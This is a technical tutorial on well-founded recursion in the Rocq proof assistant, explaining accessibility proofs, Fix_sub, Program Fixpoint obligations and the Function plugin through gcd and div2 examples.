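# Well-founded recursion in Rocq with Program Fixpoint, Function and Equations

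## Why Rocq requires termination, and how accessibility proofs supply it

Rocq, called Coq until 2025, is a proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions, stating theorems about them and constructing proofs that the computer checks. Mathematicians use it to verify theorems, and programmers use it to build software that comes with proofs, such as the C compiler CompCert. Its programming language resembles OCaml or Haskell but, unlike them, requires every function to terminate on every input. Rocq must confirm that a function does so before accepting its definition.

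Rocq's built-in check confirms termination only for structural recursion, in which every recursive call receives a syntactic part of the argument, such as the tail of a list or the predecessor of a number. Many ordinary algorithms do not recurse this way. Program Fixpoint, Function and Equations accept many of them if the user proves that the recursion terminates. All three tools build on the theory of well-founded relations.

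### Programs and proofs in one language

Programs and proofs in Rocq are both terms, and every term has a type. A proposition is a type whose terms are its proofs. For example, a proof of `forall n : nat, P n` is a function that takes a number `n` and returns a proof of `P n`. *Gallina specification language*, the Rocq Prover manual's chapter on the core syntax, treats both theorems and functions as typed "logical objects".

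Induction shows how close the two are. The natural numbers form an inductive type, `nat`, with two constructors: `O` for zero and `S` for successor, so that 2 is `S (S O)`. The reference manual of the Rocq Prover writes the induction principle for `nat` as a recursive function, which in everyday syntax looks like this:

```
fix h (n : nat) : P n :=
  match n with
  | O   => base
  | S p => step p (h p)
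  end
```

Here `base` is a proof of P O, `step` turns a proof of P p into a proof of P (S p), and the recursive call `h p` is the induction hypothesis. Calling `h n` instead of `h p` would assume the statement being proved.

Unrestricted recursion would therefore permit circular proofs. It would do the same damage through functions that look like plain arithmetic. Suppose Rocq accepted this one:

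```
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : nat := S (f n).
```

A function's unfolding equation is the lemma that the function applied to its argument equals its body. For this function it would be `f n = S (f n)`, so `f 0` would equal its own successor. But we can prove in Rocq, by induction, that no number equals its own successor. For zero, `S O = O` is impossible because different constructors build different values. For a successor, `S (S n) = S n` implies `S n = n`, which the induction hypothesis refutes. Induction is necessary here. *Inverting an obviously untrue hypothesis does not prove falsehood* describes a first attempt with the `inversion` tactic, which produced a new copy of the same problem each time. Together, the unfolding equation and the inductive proof give a proof of `False`, the proposition that should have none, and every other proposition follows from `False`.

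*Library Coinductive*, a chapter of Adam Chlipala's textbook *Certified Programming with Dependent Types*, has an even shorter example: `Fixpoint bad (u : unit) : P := bad u`, where P is any proposition. The type `unit` has a single value, `tt`, and `bad tt` would have type P, making it a proof of P even if the function were never run.

*Is Sized Typing for Coq Practical?* (2019) gives decidable type checking as another reason to require termination, besides consistency. Rocq often has to evaluate functions to check that a proof fits a proposition. For example, it accepts a one-step proof of 2 + 2 = 4 by computing the left-hand side. If a function could run forever, the check might never finish.

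Rocq's kernel, a small program, does this checking on every finished term, whether a person wrote it or a tool generated it. Trust in a Rocq proof rests on the kernel, which should reject a bad term even if a faulty tool produces one.

### The guard condition

No algorithm can decide termination for arbitrary programs, so the kernel applies a syntactic test called the guard condition. The function must have a decreasing argument, which must belong to an inductive type. The user can name this argument with an annotation such as `{struct n}`; otherwise, Rocq tries the arguments from left to right. Every recursive call must pass a term in that position that the kernel recognises as structurally smaller than the original argument.

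The main rules in the Rocq Prover manual for "structurally smaller" are short. When a function matches on its decreasing argument y, the variables that the pattern binds to the recursive components of y are smaller than y. If a term t is smaller than y, then so is t applied to any argument. A `match` expression is smaller than y if each of its branches is. Addition passes by the rule about patterns:

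```
Fixpoint add (k m : nat) {struct k} : nat :=
  match k with
  | O   => m
  | S j => S (add j m)
  end.
```

The variable j comes from the pattern `S j`, so it is a part of k. Recursion may also use a deeper part, as when a function that computes remainders modulo 2 calls itself on q for the input `S (S q)`. The rule about application is irrelevant to numbers, which are not functions, but it matters for types whose constructors store functions, such as a tree in which each node holds a function from `nat` to subtrees. Applying that function gives a subtree, which a recursive call may take as its argument.

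When evaluating a term, Rocq unfolds a recursive function only if its decreasing argument starts with a constructor. It therefore unfolds `add (S p) m` but not `add n m`, where `n` is unknown. Without this restriction, evaluation could keep unfolding a function with an unknown argument forever.

The guard condition also relies on the positivity condition, a separate test that Rocq applies to data types. The manual gives the example of a type `Lam`, which fails this test because its constructor takes a function from `Lam` to `Lam`. With the test switched off, a function on `Lam` with result type `False` passes the guard condition but loops.

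Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor replaces the pair (a, b) by (b, a mod b) until the second number is zero. Leroy, in *Well-founded recursion done right*, a short paper of 2024, starts from a definition equivalent to this one:

```
Fixpoint gcd (a b : nat) : nat :=
  match Nat.eq_dec b 0 with
  | left _  => a
  | right _ => gcd b (a mod b)
  end.
```

`Nat.eq_dec b 0` decides whether b is zero and returns either `left` with a proof of b = 0 or `right` with a proof of b <> 0. For gcd 48 18 the calls would be (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), with result 6. Rocq rejects the definition because neither argument counts as smaller in the recursive call. The first argument changes from a to b, which has no syntactic relation to a. The second changes from b to a mod b, which is the output of a division function and not a part of b. The program matches on the result of the test,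 not on b, so no variable counts as smaller than b. The recursion ends because a remainder is less than its divisor, but the guard condition cannot use this arithmetic fact. Merge sort fails for the same reason when it recurses on the two lists that a `split` function returns, as does quicksort when it recurses on filtered lists.

There is an odd exception. Pennings (2025), in *Well-founded recursion in Rocq*, a tutorial that compares the tools on this same algorithm, notes that Rocq accepts gcd as structural when the program spells out the successor:

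```
Fixpoint gcd (a b : nat) : nat :=
  match b with
  | 0    => a
  | S b' => gcd (S b') (a mod (S b'))
  end.
```

The guard check inlines the bodies of other functions where it needs to. Here `a mod (S b')` simplifies to b' minus something, and the library's subtraction always returns its first argument or a part of it. Since b' is a part of b, so is the difference. The guard therefore accepts the variant above, although Coq's official tutorial *Well-founded Recursion using Equations* concludes from the call on a remainder that there is no hope of a syntactic guard accepting gcd. That conclusion is too strong in general but holds for the `Nat.eq_dec` version. A definition that passes only because of how the library happens to implement subtraction is still a poor model for other functions.

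### Accessibility

What the guard condition lacks is a way to take in the arithmetical argument: the second number gets strictly smaller at every call, and natural numbers cannot get smaller forever. To state this for any type T, take a relation R on T and read `R y x` as "y is smaller than x". The standard library then defines which elements are accessible:

```
Inductive Acc (T : Type) (R : T -> T -> Prop) (x : T) : Prop :=
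  Acc_intro : (forall y : T, R y x -> Acc R y) -> Acc R x.
```

`Acc` has the type `forall T : Type, (T -> T -> Prop) -> T -> Prop`, and its single constructor `Acc_intro` makes x accessible if every y smaller than x is accessible. Under the usual order `lt` on the natural numbers, 0 is accessible because nothing is smaller than it. Only 0 is smaller than 1, so 1 is accessible too, then 2, and so on. If the order is reversed, no number is accessible, because a proof for 0 would need a proof for 1, which would need a proof for 2, and a term of an inductive type cannot nest constructors forever.

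Two more definitions complete the kit, as Rocq Prover's *Library Coq.Init.Wf* has them (with the arguments T and R written out here):

```
Acc_inv : forall (T : Type) (R : T -> T -> Prop) (x : T),
          Acc R x -> forall y : T, R y x -> Acc R y

well_founded (T : Type) (R : T -> T -> Prop) : Prop :=
          forall a : T, Acc R a
```

`Acc_inv` undoes the constructor. It takes an accessibility proof for x and a proof that y is smaller than x, and returns the accessibility proof for y contained in the proof for x. A relation is well-founded if every element is accessible under it.

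The textbook definition of well-foundedness is instead that no infinite descending chain exists. Accessibility implies this, and *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec*, another chapter of Chlipala's book, proves in a few lines that no accessible element starts such a chain. For the converse, *CoLoR* (2012), a Coq library about the termination of rewriting systems, needs the axioms of excluded middle and dependent choice to derive an infinite chain from a relation that is not well-founded in Rocq's sense. Accessibility is also more practical in Rocq because an accessibility proof is a tree that a program can recurse on, whereas the absence of chains is a negative statement with no parts to recurse on.

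### Recursion on the proof

That tree is what makes a non-structural function acceptable. In the words of *The Rooster and the Syntactic Bracket* (2013), "any terminating recursive fixed point can be made structural over a proof of accessibility". The library does it once and for all in a function called `Fix_F`. Let P give the result type for each argument, and let F be the body of the function that the user wants, with recursive calls replaced by calls to a parameter. The body then has this type:

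```
F : forall x : T, (forall y : T, R y x -> P y) -> P x
```

`Fix_F` ties the knot by passing itself to F as that parameter:

```
Fixpoint Fix_F (x : T) (a : Acc R x) : P x :=
  F x (fun (y : T) (h : R y x) => Fix_F y (Acc_inv a h)).
```

The construction works as follows.

1. `Fix_F` takes an accessibility proof a for x as an additional argument, and this proof, not x, is the decreasing argument.
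2. When F wants a recursive call on some y, the type of its parameter obliges it to supply h, a proof that y is smaller than x.
3. `Acc_inv a h` matches on a, finds `Acc_intro g` for some function g, and returns `g y h`, an accessibility proof for y.
4. The variable g comes from a pattern on a, so it is structurally smaller than a. By the rule about application, `g y h` is smaller too.
5. The guard condition therefore accepts the recursive call, whatever y looks like.

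The kernel has to unfold `Acc_inv` to find the match in step 3. In an older copy of the Coq library, the proof of `Acc_inv` ends with `Defined`, which lets the kernel unfold it.

`Acc R x` is a proposition, and Rocq normally does not let a program compute data by matching on a proof. For example, a function cannot return true or false depending on which side of "A or B" a proof establishes, because extraction to OCaml discards proofs. Rocq makes an exception for propositions, such as `Acc`, that have a single constructor whose arguments are all proofs. A match on such a proof has only one branch, so the result cannot depend on a choice that extraction would lose.

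Written out in full, the type of `Fix_F` and that of its wrapper `Fix` are:

```
Fix_F : forall (T : Type) (R : T -> T -> Prop) (P : T -> Type),
        (forall x : T, (forall y : T, R y x -> P y) -> P x) ->
        forall x : T, Acc R x -> P x

Fix   : forall (T : Type) (R : T -> T -> Prop), well_founded R ->
        forall P : T -> Type,
        (forall x : T, (forall y : T, R y x -> P y) -> P x) ->
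        forall x : T, P x
```

`Fix_F` needs an accessibility proof for the one x at hand. `Fix` takes a proof that the whole relation is well-founded, applies it to x to get the accessibility proof, and so returns a function with no additional argument. The Coq tutorial defines gcd with it, in essence like this:

```
Definition gcd (a b : nat) : nat :=
  Fix lt_wf (fun _ => nat -> nat)
    (fun (b : nat) (rec : forall b', b' < b -> nat -> nat) (a : nat) =>
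       match Nat.eq_dec b 0 with
       | left _   => a
       | right NE => rec (a mod b) (gcd_oblig a b NE) b
       end)
    b a.
```

The library lemma `lt_wf` proves that `lt` is well-founded, and `gcd_oblig` is a lemma that a mod b < b whenever b is not zero. The recursion runs on b alone, so b has to come first, and a becomes an argument of the result, which is why P is `nat -> nat`. Evaluating gcd 48 18 then goes down through the accessibility proof for 18, one layer per call:

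| Call (a, b) | Accessibility proof in hand | Decrease needed for the next call |
|---|---|---|
| (48, 18) | `Acc lt 18`, from `lt_wf` | 12 < 18 |
| (18, 12) | `Acc lt 12`, from inside the proof for 18 | 6 < 12 |
| (12, 6) | `Acc lt 6`, from inside the proof for 12 | 0 < 6 |
| (6, 0) | `Acc lt 0`, from inside the proof for 6 | none: the result is 6 |

*While Loops in Coq* (Nowak and Rusu, 2023) describes the usual approach, in which the user proves that some quantity decreases in a well-founded order, and Coq turns the recursive calls into calls on strict subterms of an accessibility proof. Leroy instead proposes writing the accessibility argument into the function by hand, and *A systematic approach to "Well-founded recursion done right"* (2026) develops this into a general design pattern.

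### Obligations and measures

Either way, the user must prove that the relation is well-founded and that the arguments of the recursive calls are smaller than the input, as *Inductive and Coinductive Components of Corecursive Functions in Coq* (2008) explains. A proof that a tool requires before it completes a definition is called an obligation. Each definition has one well-foundedness obligation, which for gcd is `well_founded lt`, and the existing lemma `lt_wf` proves it. Each recursive call has its own decrease obligation, so gcd has one and quicksort, which calls itself on two sublists, has two.

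Both kinds of obligation are needed, as the function with f n = S (f n) shows. If the relation is `lt`, the decrease obligation is n < n, which is false. If the relation instead makes every number smaller than every number, including itself, the decrease obligation is trivial, but the relation is not well-founded, so the well-foundedness obligation cannot be proved.

The decrease obligation for gcd is `forall a b, b <> 0 -> a mod b < b`. Leroy proves it in one line with a library lemma about remainders and an arithmetic tactic. The hypothesis `b <> 0` is necessary because no natural number is less than 0, and it is available in the obligation only because `Nat.eq_dec` returns a proof along with its answer. A test that returned only true or false could leave the user with a false goal. For this reason, the merge sort in *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec* replaces a boolean comparison of list lengths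 with one that returns a proof.

Many well-founded relations come from a measure, a function from the arguments to an ordered type, usually the natural numbers. If m is a measure on T, then "m y < m x" is a well-founded relation on T. The library contains a general proof of this, so the user only has to show that the measure decreases at each recursive call. For quicksort the measure is the length of the list, and for gcd it is the second argument.

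Euclid's algorithm can use its second argument as the measure, because that argument decreases at every recursive call. The Coq tutorial remarks that the algorithm terminates because the sum of the two arguments strictly decreases. This holds for gcd 48 18, where the sums are 66, 30, 18 and 6. But gcd 18 48 first calls gcd 48 18, because 18 mod 48 is 18, so the sum stays at 66 while the second argument falls from 48 to 18. With the sum as measure, the decrease obligation is false, and so unprovable, whenever the first argument is the smaller one, even though the function terminates. The sum does work for the variant the tutorial then defines, which subtracts the smaller number from the larger.

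Some functions have no simple measure that decreases at every recursive call. Ackermann's function may call itself with a much larger second argument, so the tutorial uses a lexicographic order on pairs, in which a pair is smaller if its first component is smaller, or if the first components are equal and the second is smaller.

### Closing a proof

The user proves an obligation like any other lemma, usually with tactics, and the command that closes the proof determines how Rocq stores it. With `Qed`, the kernel checks the finished term and Rocq stores it as opaque, so evaluation cannot unfold it. This suits most lemmas, since later work needs only their statements.

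Like `Qed`, `Defined` has the kernel check the proof term, but it stores the term as transparent so that evaluation can unfold it. `Fix` computes by taking apart an accessibility proof one constructor at a time, so an opaque proof can prevent an accepted function from reducing fully.

`Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and records its statement as an axiom. The Coq tutorial uses it for `gcd_oblig`, which is harmless because the statement is true, but Rocq would also have accepted a false one.

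Extraction translates a Rocq function into OCaml or another language and erases the proofs inside it. An extracted gcd takes only two numbers and does not pattern-match on an accessibility proof.

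## Program Fixpoint: obligations from holes in the program

A user who writes gcd with `Fix` has to put the proof `gcd_oblig a b NE` inside the program, as an argument of the recursive call. Program, an extension of Rocq by Matthieu Sozeau, accepts the algorithm without the proof. It leaves a hole wherever the finished term needs a proof and turns each hole into an obligation. `Program Definition` does this for ordinary definitions and `Program Fixpoint` for recursive functions.

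### Subset types

Program is built around subset types. Each value of type `{x : T | P x}` is a pair of an element x of T and a proof of P x, so in ordinary Rocq the number 3 alone does not belong to `{x : nat | x < 5}`. Program type-checks the user's text in a more permissive system called Russell, in which an element of T may also stand for an element of a subset of T. Sozeau's chapter of the Rocq Prover manual traces the technique to PVS, another proof assistant, whose type checker generates proof conditions in the same way.

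Program then translates the text into an ordinary Rocq term, a step called elaboration. Where the text uses an element of the subset as an element of T, Program inserts a projection that drops the proof. In the other direction it builds the pair and leaves a hole for the proof. The manual has a small example equivalent to this one:

```
Program Definition copy (k : nat) : {r : nat | r = k} :=
  if sumbool_of_bool (Nat.leb k 0) then 0 else S (pred k).
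```

Both branches are plain numbers, but the declared type requires a number with a proof that it equals `k`. Program therefore creates two obligations, `0 = k` for the first branch and `S (pred k) = k` for the second. Each has the outcome of the test, `Nat.leb k 0 = true` or `Nat.leb k 0 = false`, as a hypothesis. The function `sumbool_of_bool` provides this hypothesis by converting a boolean into a result that carries a proof. Program gives `if` no special treatment, so without the conversion the user would have to prove `0 = k` for an arbitrary `k`.

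In each branch of a `match`, Program adds an equation between the pattern and the matched term. If a pattern overlaps with an earlier one, it also adds the hypothesis that the earlier pattern did not apply. Writing an explicit `return` or `in` clause on the `match` turns this off. Similarly, `let '(l1, l2) := split l in ...` records that the pair equals `split l`, but the same line without the apostrophe does not. Without the apostrophe, the decrease obligations in merge sort would be unprovable, because they would be about two lists with no stated connection to `l`.

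### From gcd to Fix_sub

In Program, gcd looks almost like the definition that plain Rocq rejects:

```
Program Fixpoint gcd (a b : nat) {wf lt b} : nat :=
  match b with
  | 0 => a
  | _ => gcd b (a mod b)
  end.
```

The annotation `{wf lt b}` specifies a relation, `lt`, and the term that decreases under it, `b`. It is equivalent to `{measure b lt}` and, because `lt` is the default relation for measures, to `{measure b}`. Pennings defines gcd this way and prints the term that Program builds. The code that builds it is in Rocq Prover's *comFixpoint.ml*, the source file that implements the command.

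1. Program packs the arguments a and b into a single value p of type `{_ : nat & nat}`. This is a type of dependent pairs, in which the type of the second component may mention the first. The projections `projT1 p` and `projT2 p` recover a and b.
2. It turns the measure into a relation on pairs with the library function `MR`, where `MR R m x y` means `R (m x) (m y)`. For gcd, a pair q is smaller than p if `projT2 q < projT2 p`.
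3. Inside the body, gcd has an additional implicit argument named `recproof`, a proof that the arguments of the call are smaller than the current ones. The user does not write this argument, so every recursive call contains a hole.
4. Program adds the equations to the branches of the `match`. The wildcard branch also gets the hypothesis 0 <> b, because the pattern 0 comes before it.
5. It passes the resulting body to a library function called `Fix_sub`, along with one more hole for the proof that the relation is well-founded.

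`Fix_sub` is a variant of `Fix`. The Coq Development Team's *Wf.v*, from the library of Coq 8.16, defines it in essence like this:

```
Fixpoint Fix_F_sub (x : A) (a : Acc R x) : P x :=
  F_sub x (fun s : {y : A | R y x} =>
    Fix_F_sub (proj1_sig s) (Acc_inv a (proj2_sig s))).
```

Definition Fix_sub (x : A) := Fix_F_sub x (Rwf x).
```

Here `F_sub` is the body of the user's function and `Rwf` is the proof that `R` is well-founded. The recursion is on the accessibility proof `a`, as in `Fix_F`. The only difference is that a recursive call takes one argument `s`, of a subset type, that contains both the new value and the proof that it is smaller than `x`. The functions `proj1_sig` and `proj2_sig` extract the value and the proof, respectively.

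With some type arguments shortened to `_`, the finished gcd looks like this:

```
Definition gcd_func : {_ : nat & nat} -> nat :=
  Fix_sub {_ : nat & nat}
    (MR lt (fun p => projT2 p))
    gcd_func_obligation_3
    (fun _ => nat)
    (fun p (gcd' : {q : {_ : nat & nat} | projT2 q < projT2 p} -> nat) =>
       match projT2 p as b' return (b' = projT2 p -> nat) with
       | 0   => fun _ => projT1 p
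       | S n => fun Heq =>
           gcd' (exist _ (existT _ (projT2 p) (projT1 p mod projT2 p))
                  (gcd_func_obligation_1 (projT1 p) (projT2 p) (S n)
                     (gcd_func_obligation_2 n) Heq))
       end eq_refl).
```

Definition gcd (a b : nat) : nat := gcd_func (existT _ a b).
```

Each branch of the `match` is now a function that takes an equation as an argument, and the `eq_refl` at the end supplies it. The last definition, which Program adds only for functions with more than one argument, restores the two-argument form.

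### The obligations for gcd and div2

The term for gcd refers to three obligations. The first is the decrease obligation, a mod b < b, with 0 <> b as a hypothesis. The second, 0 <> S n, justifies that hypothesis for the values that reach the wildcard branch. The third is well-foundedness. In Pennings's session, Rocq proves the last two automatically, and he proves the first with the library lemma `Nat.mod_upper_bound`. Because a plain `match` on b now supplies the hypothesis 0 <> b, gcd no longer needs `Nat.eq_dec`.

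The number of obligations grows when the result type carries a specification. The manual's main example is a function that halves a number and returns the half with a proof that it is correct:

```
Program Fixpoint div2 (k : nat) {measure k} :
    {h : nat | k = 2 * h \/ k = 2 * h + 1} :=
  match k with
  | S (S p) => S (div2 p)
  | _ => 0
  end.
```

Program generates six obligations for it:

| No. | Statement, simplified | Where it comes from |
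|---|---|---|
| 1 | p < k, given S (S p) = k | the recursive call |
| 2 | S (S p) is 2h or 2h + 1, where h is S (div2 p) | the result of the first branch |
| 3 | k is 2 · 0 or 2 · 0 + 1, given that k is not of the form S (S p) | the result of the second branch |
| 4 | 0 is not of the form S (S p) | the wildcard, for the value 0 |
| 5 | 1 is not of the form S (S p) | the wildcard, for the value 1 |
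| 6 | the relation given by the measure is well-founded | `Fix_sub` |

Only obligations 1 and 6 concern termination. Without the annotation, div2 is an ordinary structural function, since p is a part of S (S p). The manual's output for that version has four obligations. Obligations 4 and 5 arise because Rocq compiles the user's single wildcard into separate branches for 0 and 1 and has to justify the added hypothesis in each.

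In the manual's session, Rocq proves obligation 1 automatically and leaves five open, including obligation 6, although it proved the matching obligation for gcd automatically. The results probably differ because the two sessions had loaded different modules. The manual's example imports three modules of Corelib, the small library that comes with Rocq itself, whereas the lemma `lt_wf` is in the larger standard library. The same definition can therefore leave different obligations open depending on what a file loads.

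### Commands for proving obligations

Program first runs a default tactic, `program_simpl`, on every obligation. The tactic also runs when the user starts to prove an obligation by hand, so the user sees a simplified goal. For gcd, it eliminates the equation between b and the pattern by substitution, leaving the goal `a mod b < b` with the hypothesis `0 <> b`.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Obligations` | lists the open obligations |
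| `Next Obligation` | starts the proof of the next open obligation |
| `Obligation 3` | starts the proof of obligation 3 |
| `Final Obligation` | like `Next Obligation`, but fails at the end of the proof if any obligation is still open |
| `Solve Obligations with t` | tries the tactic t on each open obligation |
| `Solve All Obligations with t` | does the same for every unfinished definition |
| `Obligation Tactic := t` | replaces the default tactic by t |
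| `Preterm` | prints the term that Program will send to the kernel |

`Final Obligation` is useful because automation changes. If a new library version proves fewer obligations automatically, a script made of `Next Obligation` commands may run to its end with one obligation still open, and the error will appear only at the first use of the function. `Final Obligation` raises the error in the obligation proofs instead. It first runs the automatic solver on any remaining obligations.

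Outside a section, an `Obligation Tactic` setting without an explicit locality also takes effect in every file that imports the module. Importing a library can thus change which obligations a later definition leaves open. Marking the setting `local` prevents this.

A further flag, `Transparent Obligations`, governs how Rocq stores the proofs. By default Rocq declares all obligations transparent, and with the flag off it works out which of them can be opaque. (`Admit Obligations` accepts all open obligations without proof.)

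### When the function exists

After the `Program Fixpoint` command for div2, Rocq reports that div2 "has type-checked, generating 6 obligations". Later definitions cannot use div2 yet. Rocq Prover's *Module Declare*, the developers' documentation of this part of the system, describes how the definition is completed. Program turns the holes into obligations and keeps the incomplete definition in its own table, because the kernel cannot check a term with holes. As the user proves each obligation, Rocq stores it as a separate constant, such as `div2_obligation_1`. After the last proof, Rocq fills the holes, and the kernel checks the complete term and adds it to the environment.

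For a function with several arguments, such as `gcd`, Program first adds `gcd_func` to the environment and then declares `gcd` itself. The kernel checks both, so a mistake in Program's elaboration could at worst produce a different function from the one the user intended.

Obligations are ordered because a later statement can refer to an earlier proof. Obligation 2 of div2 contains the term `div2 p`, and that call already includes the proof of obligation 1. After one obligation is closed, Rocq retries the automatic tactic on the others, so a single `Qed` sometimes completes the whole definition. Rocq checks for open obligations before it closes a section or module, according to Rocq Prover's *Module Declare.Obls*.

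### Structural definitions and transparent proofs

`Program Fixpoint` also accepts structurally recursive functions, without a `wf` or `measure` annotation. Program then builds an ordinary recursive function, and the finished term must pass the guard condition. In this case, according to the manual, if the function being defined appears in the context of an obligation, the obligation's proof must end with `Defined`.

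This is because the proof becomes part of the function's body. A proof with the function in its context could contain recursive calls, which the kernel must also check against the guard condition, and it cannot do so if the proof is opaque. Obligation 2 of `div2` has the function in its context because it is a statement about the value of `div2 p`. Program removes the function from the context of obligations that do not need it, so those may end with `Qed`.

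The problem does not arise with a measure or a well-founded relation, because the recursive function is a parameter of the body and its type requires a decrease proof with every call, including any call inside an obligation. The only structural recursion is in `Fix_F_sub`, which passed the guard condition when Rocq compiled the library.

Structural recursion on an argument from a subset type fails for a different reason. Suppose x has type `{x : A | P x}` and the function calls itself on b, a part of x. Before the call, Program has to pair b with a proof that P holds of b. This pair does not count as a part of x under the guard condition, so Rocq reports an ill-formed recursive definition. The manual recommends using a measure such as the size of x, but notes that this rules out mutual recursion, in which two functions call each other.

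### Reasoning about the finished function

For gcd the user will next want to prove that the result really is the greatest common divisor. Program gives little help with this. It generates no unfolding equation and no functional induction principle, and the tactic `simpl`, which normally evaluates a function one step, does not turn `gcd a 0` into a. The user has to prove the unfolding equation from a library lemma, `fix_sub_eq`. Without the arguments that stay the same throughout, its statement is:

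```
fix_sub_eq :
  (forall (x : A) (f g : forall y : {y : A | R y x}, P (proj1_sig y)),
     (forall y, f y = g y) -> F_sub x f = F_sub x g) ->
  forall x : A,
    Fix_sub x = F_sub x (fun y => Fix_sub (proj1_sig y))
```

The last line is the unfolding equation. Everything before `forall x : A, Fix_sub x` is a premise, named `F_ext` in *Wf.v*. It requires that if two functions f and g agree on every argument, then the body gives the same result whether its recursive calls go to f or to g.

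The equation depends on this, obvious as it sounds. One step of evaluation turns `Fix_sub x` into the body, with recursive calls that use the accessibility proofs stored inside the proof for x. On the right-hand side, `Fix_sub (proj1_sig y)` uses the proof that `Rwf` gives for y. The two sides agree only if the result of a call does not depend on which accessibility proof it uses. *Wf.v* proves this by well-founded induction. In the induction step, the body receives two functions that agree on every smaller argument, and the proof must show that the body returns the same result for both. This would follow from functional extensionality, which would make the two functions equal. Functional extensionality is not a theorem of Rocq, so the lemma takes this step as a premise, which the user must prove.

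### When the premise needs an axiom

The premise of `fix_sub_eq` concerns one particular function body, and the user can try to prove it. It is much weaker than functional extensionality, a claim about all functions. Pennings, however, writes that the lemma carries a hidden functional extensionality hypothesis and is therefore axiomatic, and he counts this against Program Fixpoint. Leroy also lists drawbacks of the existing tools, and Pennings reports that his own ratings, which cover the use of axioms, mostly agree with Leroy's.

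Pennings's tutorial contains a short proof of the premise for gcd, by cases on b. If b is 0, the body returns a with no recursive call, so the two sides are identical. If b is S n, the two sides are f and g applied to the same argument, the pair (S n, a mod S n) with its decrease proof, so they are equal by hypothesis. The proof uses no axiom. Pennings proves the equation for `gcd a 0` this way and leaves the one for `gcd a (S b)` admitted, with a comment that the proof is identical. The premise is the same for both equations, so the second needs no axiom either.

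The same argument works for the many other functions that return plain data and use the recursive function only by applying it. Some need an additional lemma. For example, if the body passes the recursive function to `map`, the user must show that `map` gives equal lists for two functions that agree on every element, which follows by induction on the list. If a decrease proof contains the recursive function, as the automatic proof of obligation 1 for div2 does, f and g may receive different proofs of the same inequality. This is harmless for `<` on the natural numbers, because the equality of any two proofs of m < n is provable in Rocq without axioms.

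In the Rocq forum thread *Equations and FE*, Gert likewise says that users can often prove premises of this kind without functional extensionality.

An axiom becomes necessary when the body returns a function. The `Fix` version of gcd does so, since it takes a only after the recursion on b. There the premise requires a proof that

```
(fun a => ... f (a mod b) ... b) = (fun a => ... g (a mod b) ... b)
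```

By hypothesis, the two sides agree for each a, but concluding that the two functions are equal requires functional extensionality. Program avoids the problem for gcd by packing a and b into one pair, so the result is a number. It does not pack arguments that come after the colon, so a definition with result type `nat -> nat` would have the same problem. The user could still prove the equation for each a separately, by direct induction without `fix_sub_eq`.

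Results that carry proofs are harder. div2 returns a number paired with a proof, and that proof is obligation 2 applied to the recursive function. If g replaces f, the numbers agree by hypothesis but the attached proofs are different terms, and two pairs in a subset type are equal only if their proofs are equal too. For div2, a user could still avoid axioms with some effort, because the two halves of the "or" exclude each other and proofs of equations between natural numbers are unique. There is no such lemma for an arbitrary property, so the user needs functional extensionality or proof irrelevance, the axiom that any two proofs of a proposition are equal. However, a function like div2 has less need of an unfolding equation, since its main property is already in its type.

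The library also offers a shortcut that always uses the axiom. The Rocq Development Team's *WfExtensionality.v* contains a lemma `fix_sub_eq_ext`, which is `fix_sub_eq` without the premise. Its proof uses functional extensionality to conclude that f and g are equal, then replaces one with the other. The tactic `unfold_sub` applies this lemma to unfold a function once. Debian's *ProgramWf.v*, a test file, uses the tactic to prove the unfolding equation of a function `merge` that returns 0 for 0 and otherwise calls itself on the predecessor. This body is simple enough that the case split would have proved the premise. A theorem proved with `unfold_sub` therefore depends on functional extensionality even when the function does not require it.

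So Pennings's objection holds for `unfold_sub` and for some function bodies, but not for `fix_sub_eq` in general or for his own gcd. It does not affect the definition, because `Fix_sub` uses no axiom. Only theorems that the user proves later can depend on functional extensionality.

An unfolding equation does not give the user an induction principle. Pennings proves his gcd correct by well-founded induction on b, and he has to state the claim for all a because the recursive call changes both arguments. The lemma `Fix_F_sub_rect` in *Wf.v* offers an alternative that needs no unfolding equation. It proves a property of every result if one application of the body preserves that property. For gcd, the user assumes that the recursive call returns the greatest common divisor of b and a mod b, and shows that the same number is the greatest common divisor of a and b. The lemma has no extensionality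 premise because it works with whatever accessibility proof the call uses. However, the user has to state the property for the packed pair and work with the elaborated body, including its projections and the equations in its branches.

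## Function: a termination proof followed by generated lemmas

`Function` generates an unfolding equation and a functional induction principle, which Program Fixpoint leaves to the user. It is part of the FunInd plugin, which requires Rocq's standard library.

The Rocq Prover manual credits its treatment of well-founded recursion to two groups of researchers. Antonia Balaa and Yves Bertot worked on obtaining a function and its unfolding equation, which they call a fixed-point equation. A 2002 prototype survives as Rocq Prover's *package coq-recursive-definition* (2018). The user supplied the equation, a measure and a well-founded relation, and the tool generated the function and a theorem stating the equation.

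The other approach, described in *Defining and Reasoning About Recursive Functions* (Barthe, Forest and colleagues, 2006), starts from the graph of a function, the relation between its arguments and its results. The paper's tool writes the graph as an inductive relation, which is possible even for a program that does not terminate. It then proves that the relation represents a function, and generates induction principles and an unfolding equation. `Function` combines ideas from both approaches, using a termination proof to define the function and the graph to reason about it.

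### Two annotations for gcd

The body of gcd is the same as in Program, and so is the `wf` annotation:

```
From Stdlib Require Import Arith FunInd Recdef.

Function gcd (a b : nat) {wf lt b} : nat :=
  match b with
  | 0 => a
  | _ => gcd b (a mod b)
  end.
- auto using Nat.mod_upper_bound.
- apply lt_wf.
Defined.
```

The command opens an interactive proof with two goals, and the three lines after the definition are that proof, much as Pennings gives it. The goals are:

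```
forall a b n : nat, b = S n -> a mod S n < S n
well_founded lt
```

The first is the decrease obligation and the second is the well-foundedness obligation. The user can prove Program's obligations separately, but these two are parts of a single proof, and `gcd` does not exist until the user completes that proof. A structural definition does not open a proof, according to the Rocq 9.1 source in the OCaml package `rocq-runtime`.

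With `{measure id b}` in place of `{wf lt b}`, only the decrease obligation remains, because the plugin proves well-foundedness using `well_founded_ltof`, a general lemma about measures from Rocq Prover's *Library Stdlib.Arith.Wf_nat*. A measure in `Function` is a function from the decreasing argument to `nat`, and for gcd it can be the identity function `id`.

Both `Function` annotations name one decreasing argument, so a definition that terminates because a + b decreases has to take a and b as a single pair. Program's `measure` accepts any term built from the arguments, including a + b.

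### Enough iterations of the body

As with `Fix`, the construction starts from the body with a parameter in place of the recursive call, but here the parameter takes no decrease proof. The plugin calls this body `gcd_F`:

```
Definition gcd_F (f : nat -> nat -> nat) (a b : nat) : nat :=
  match b with
  | 0 => a
  | _ => f b (a mod b)
  end.
```

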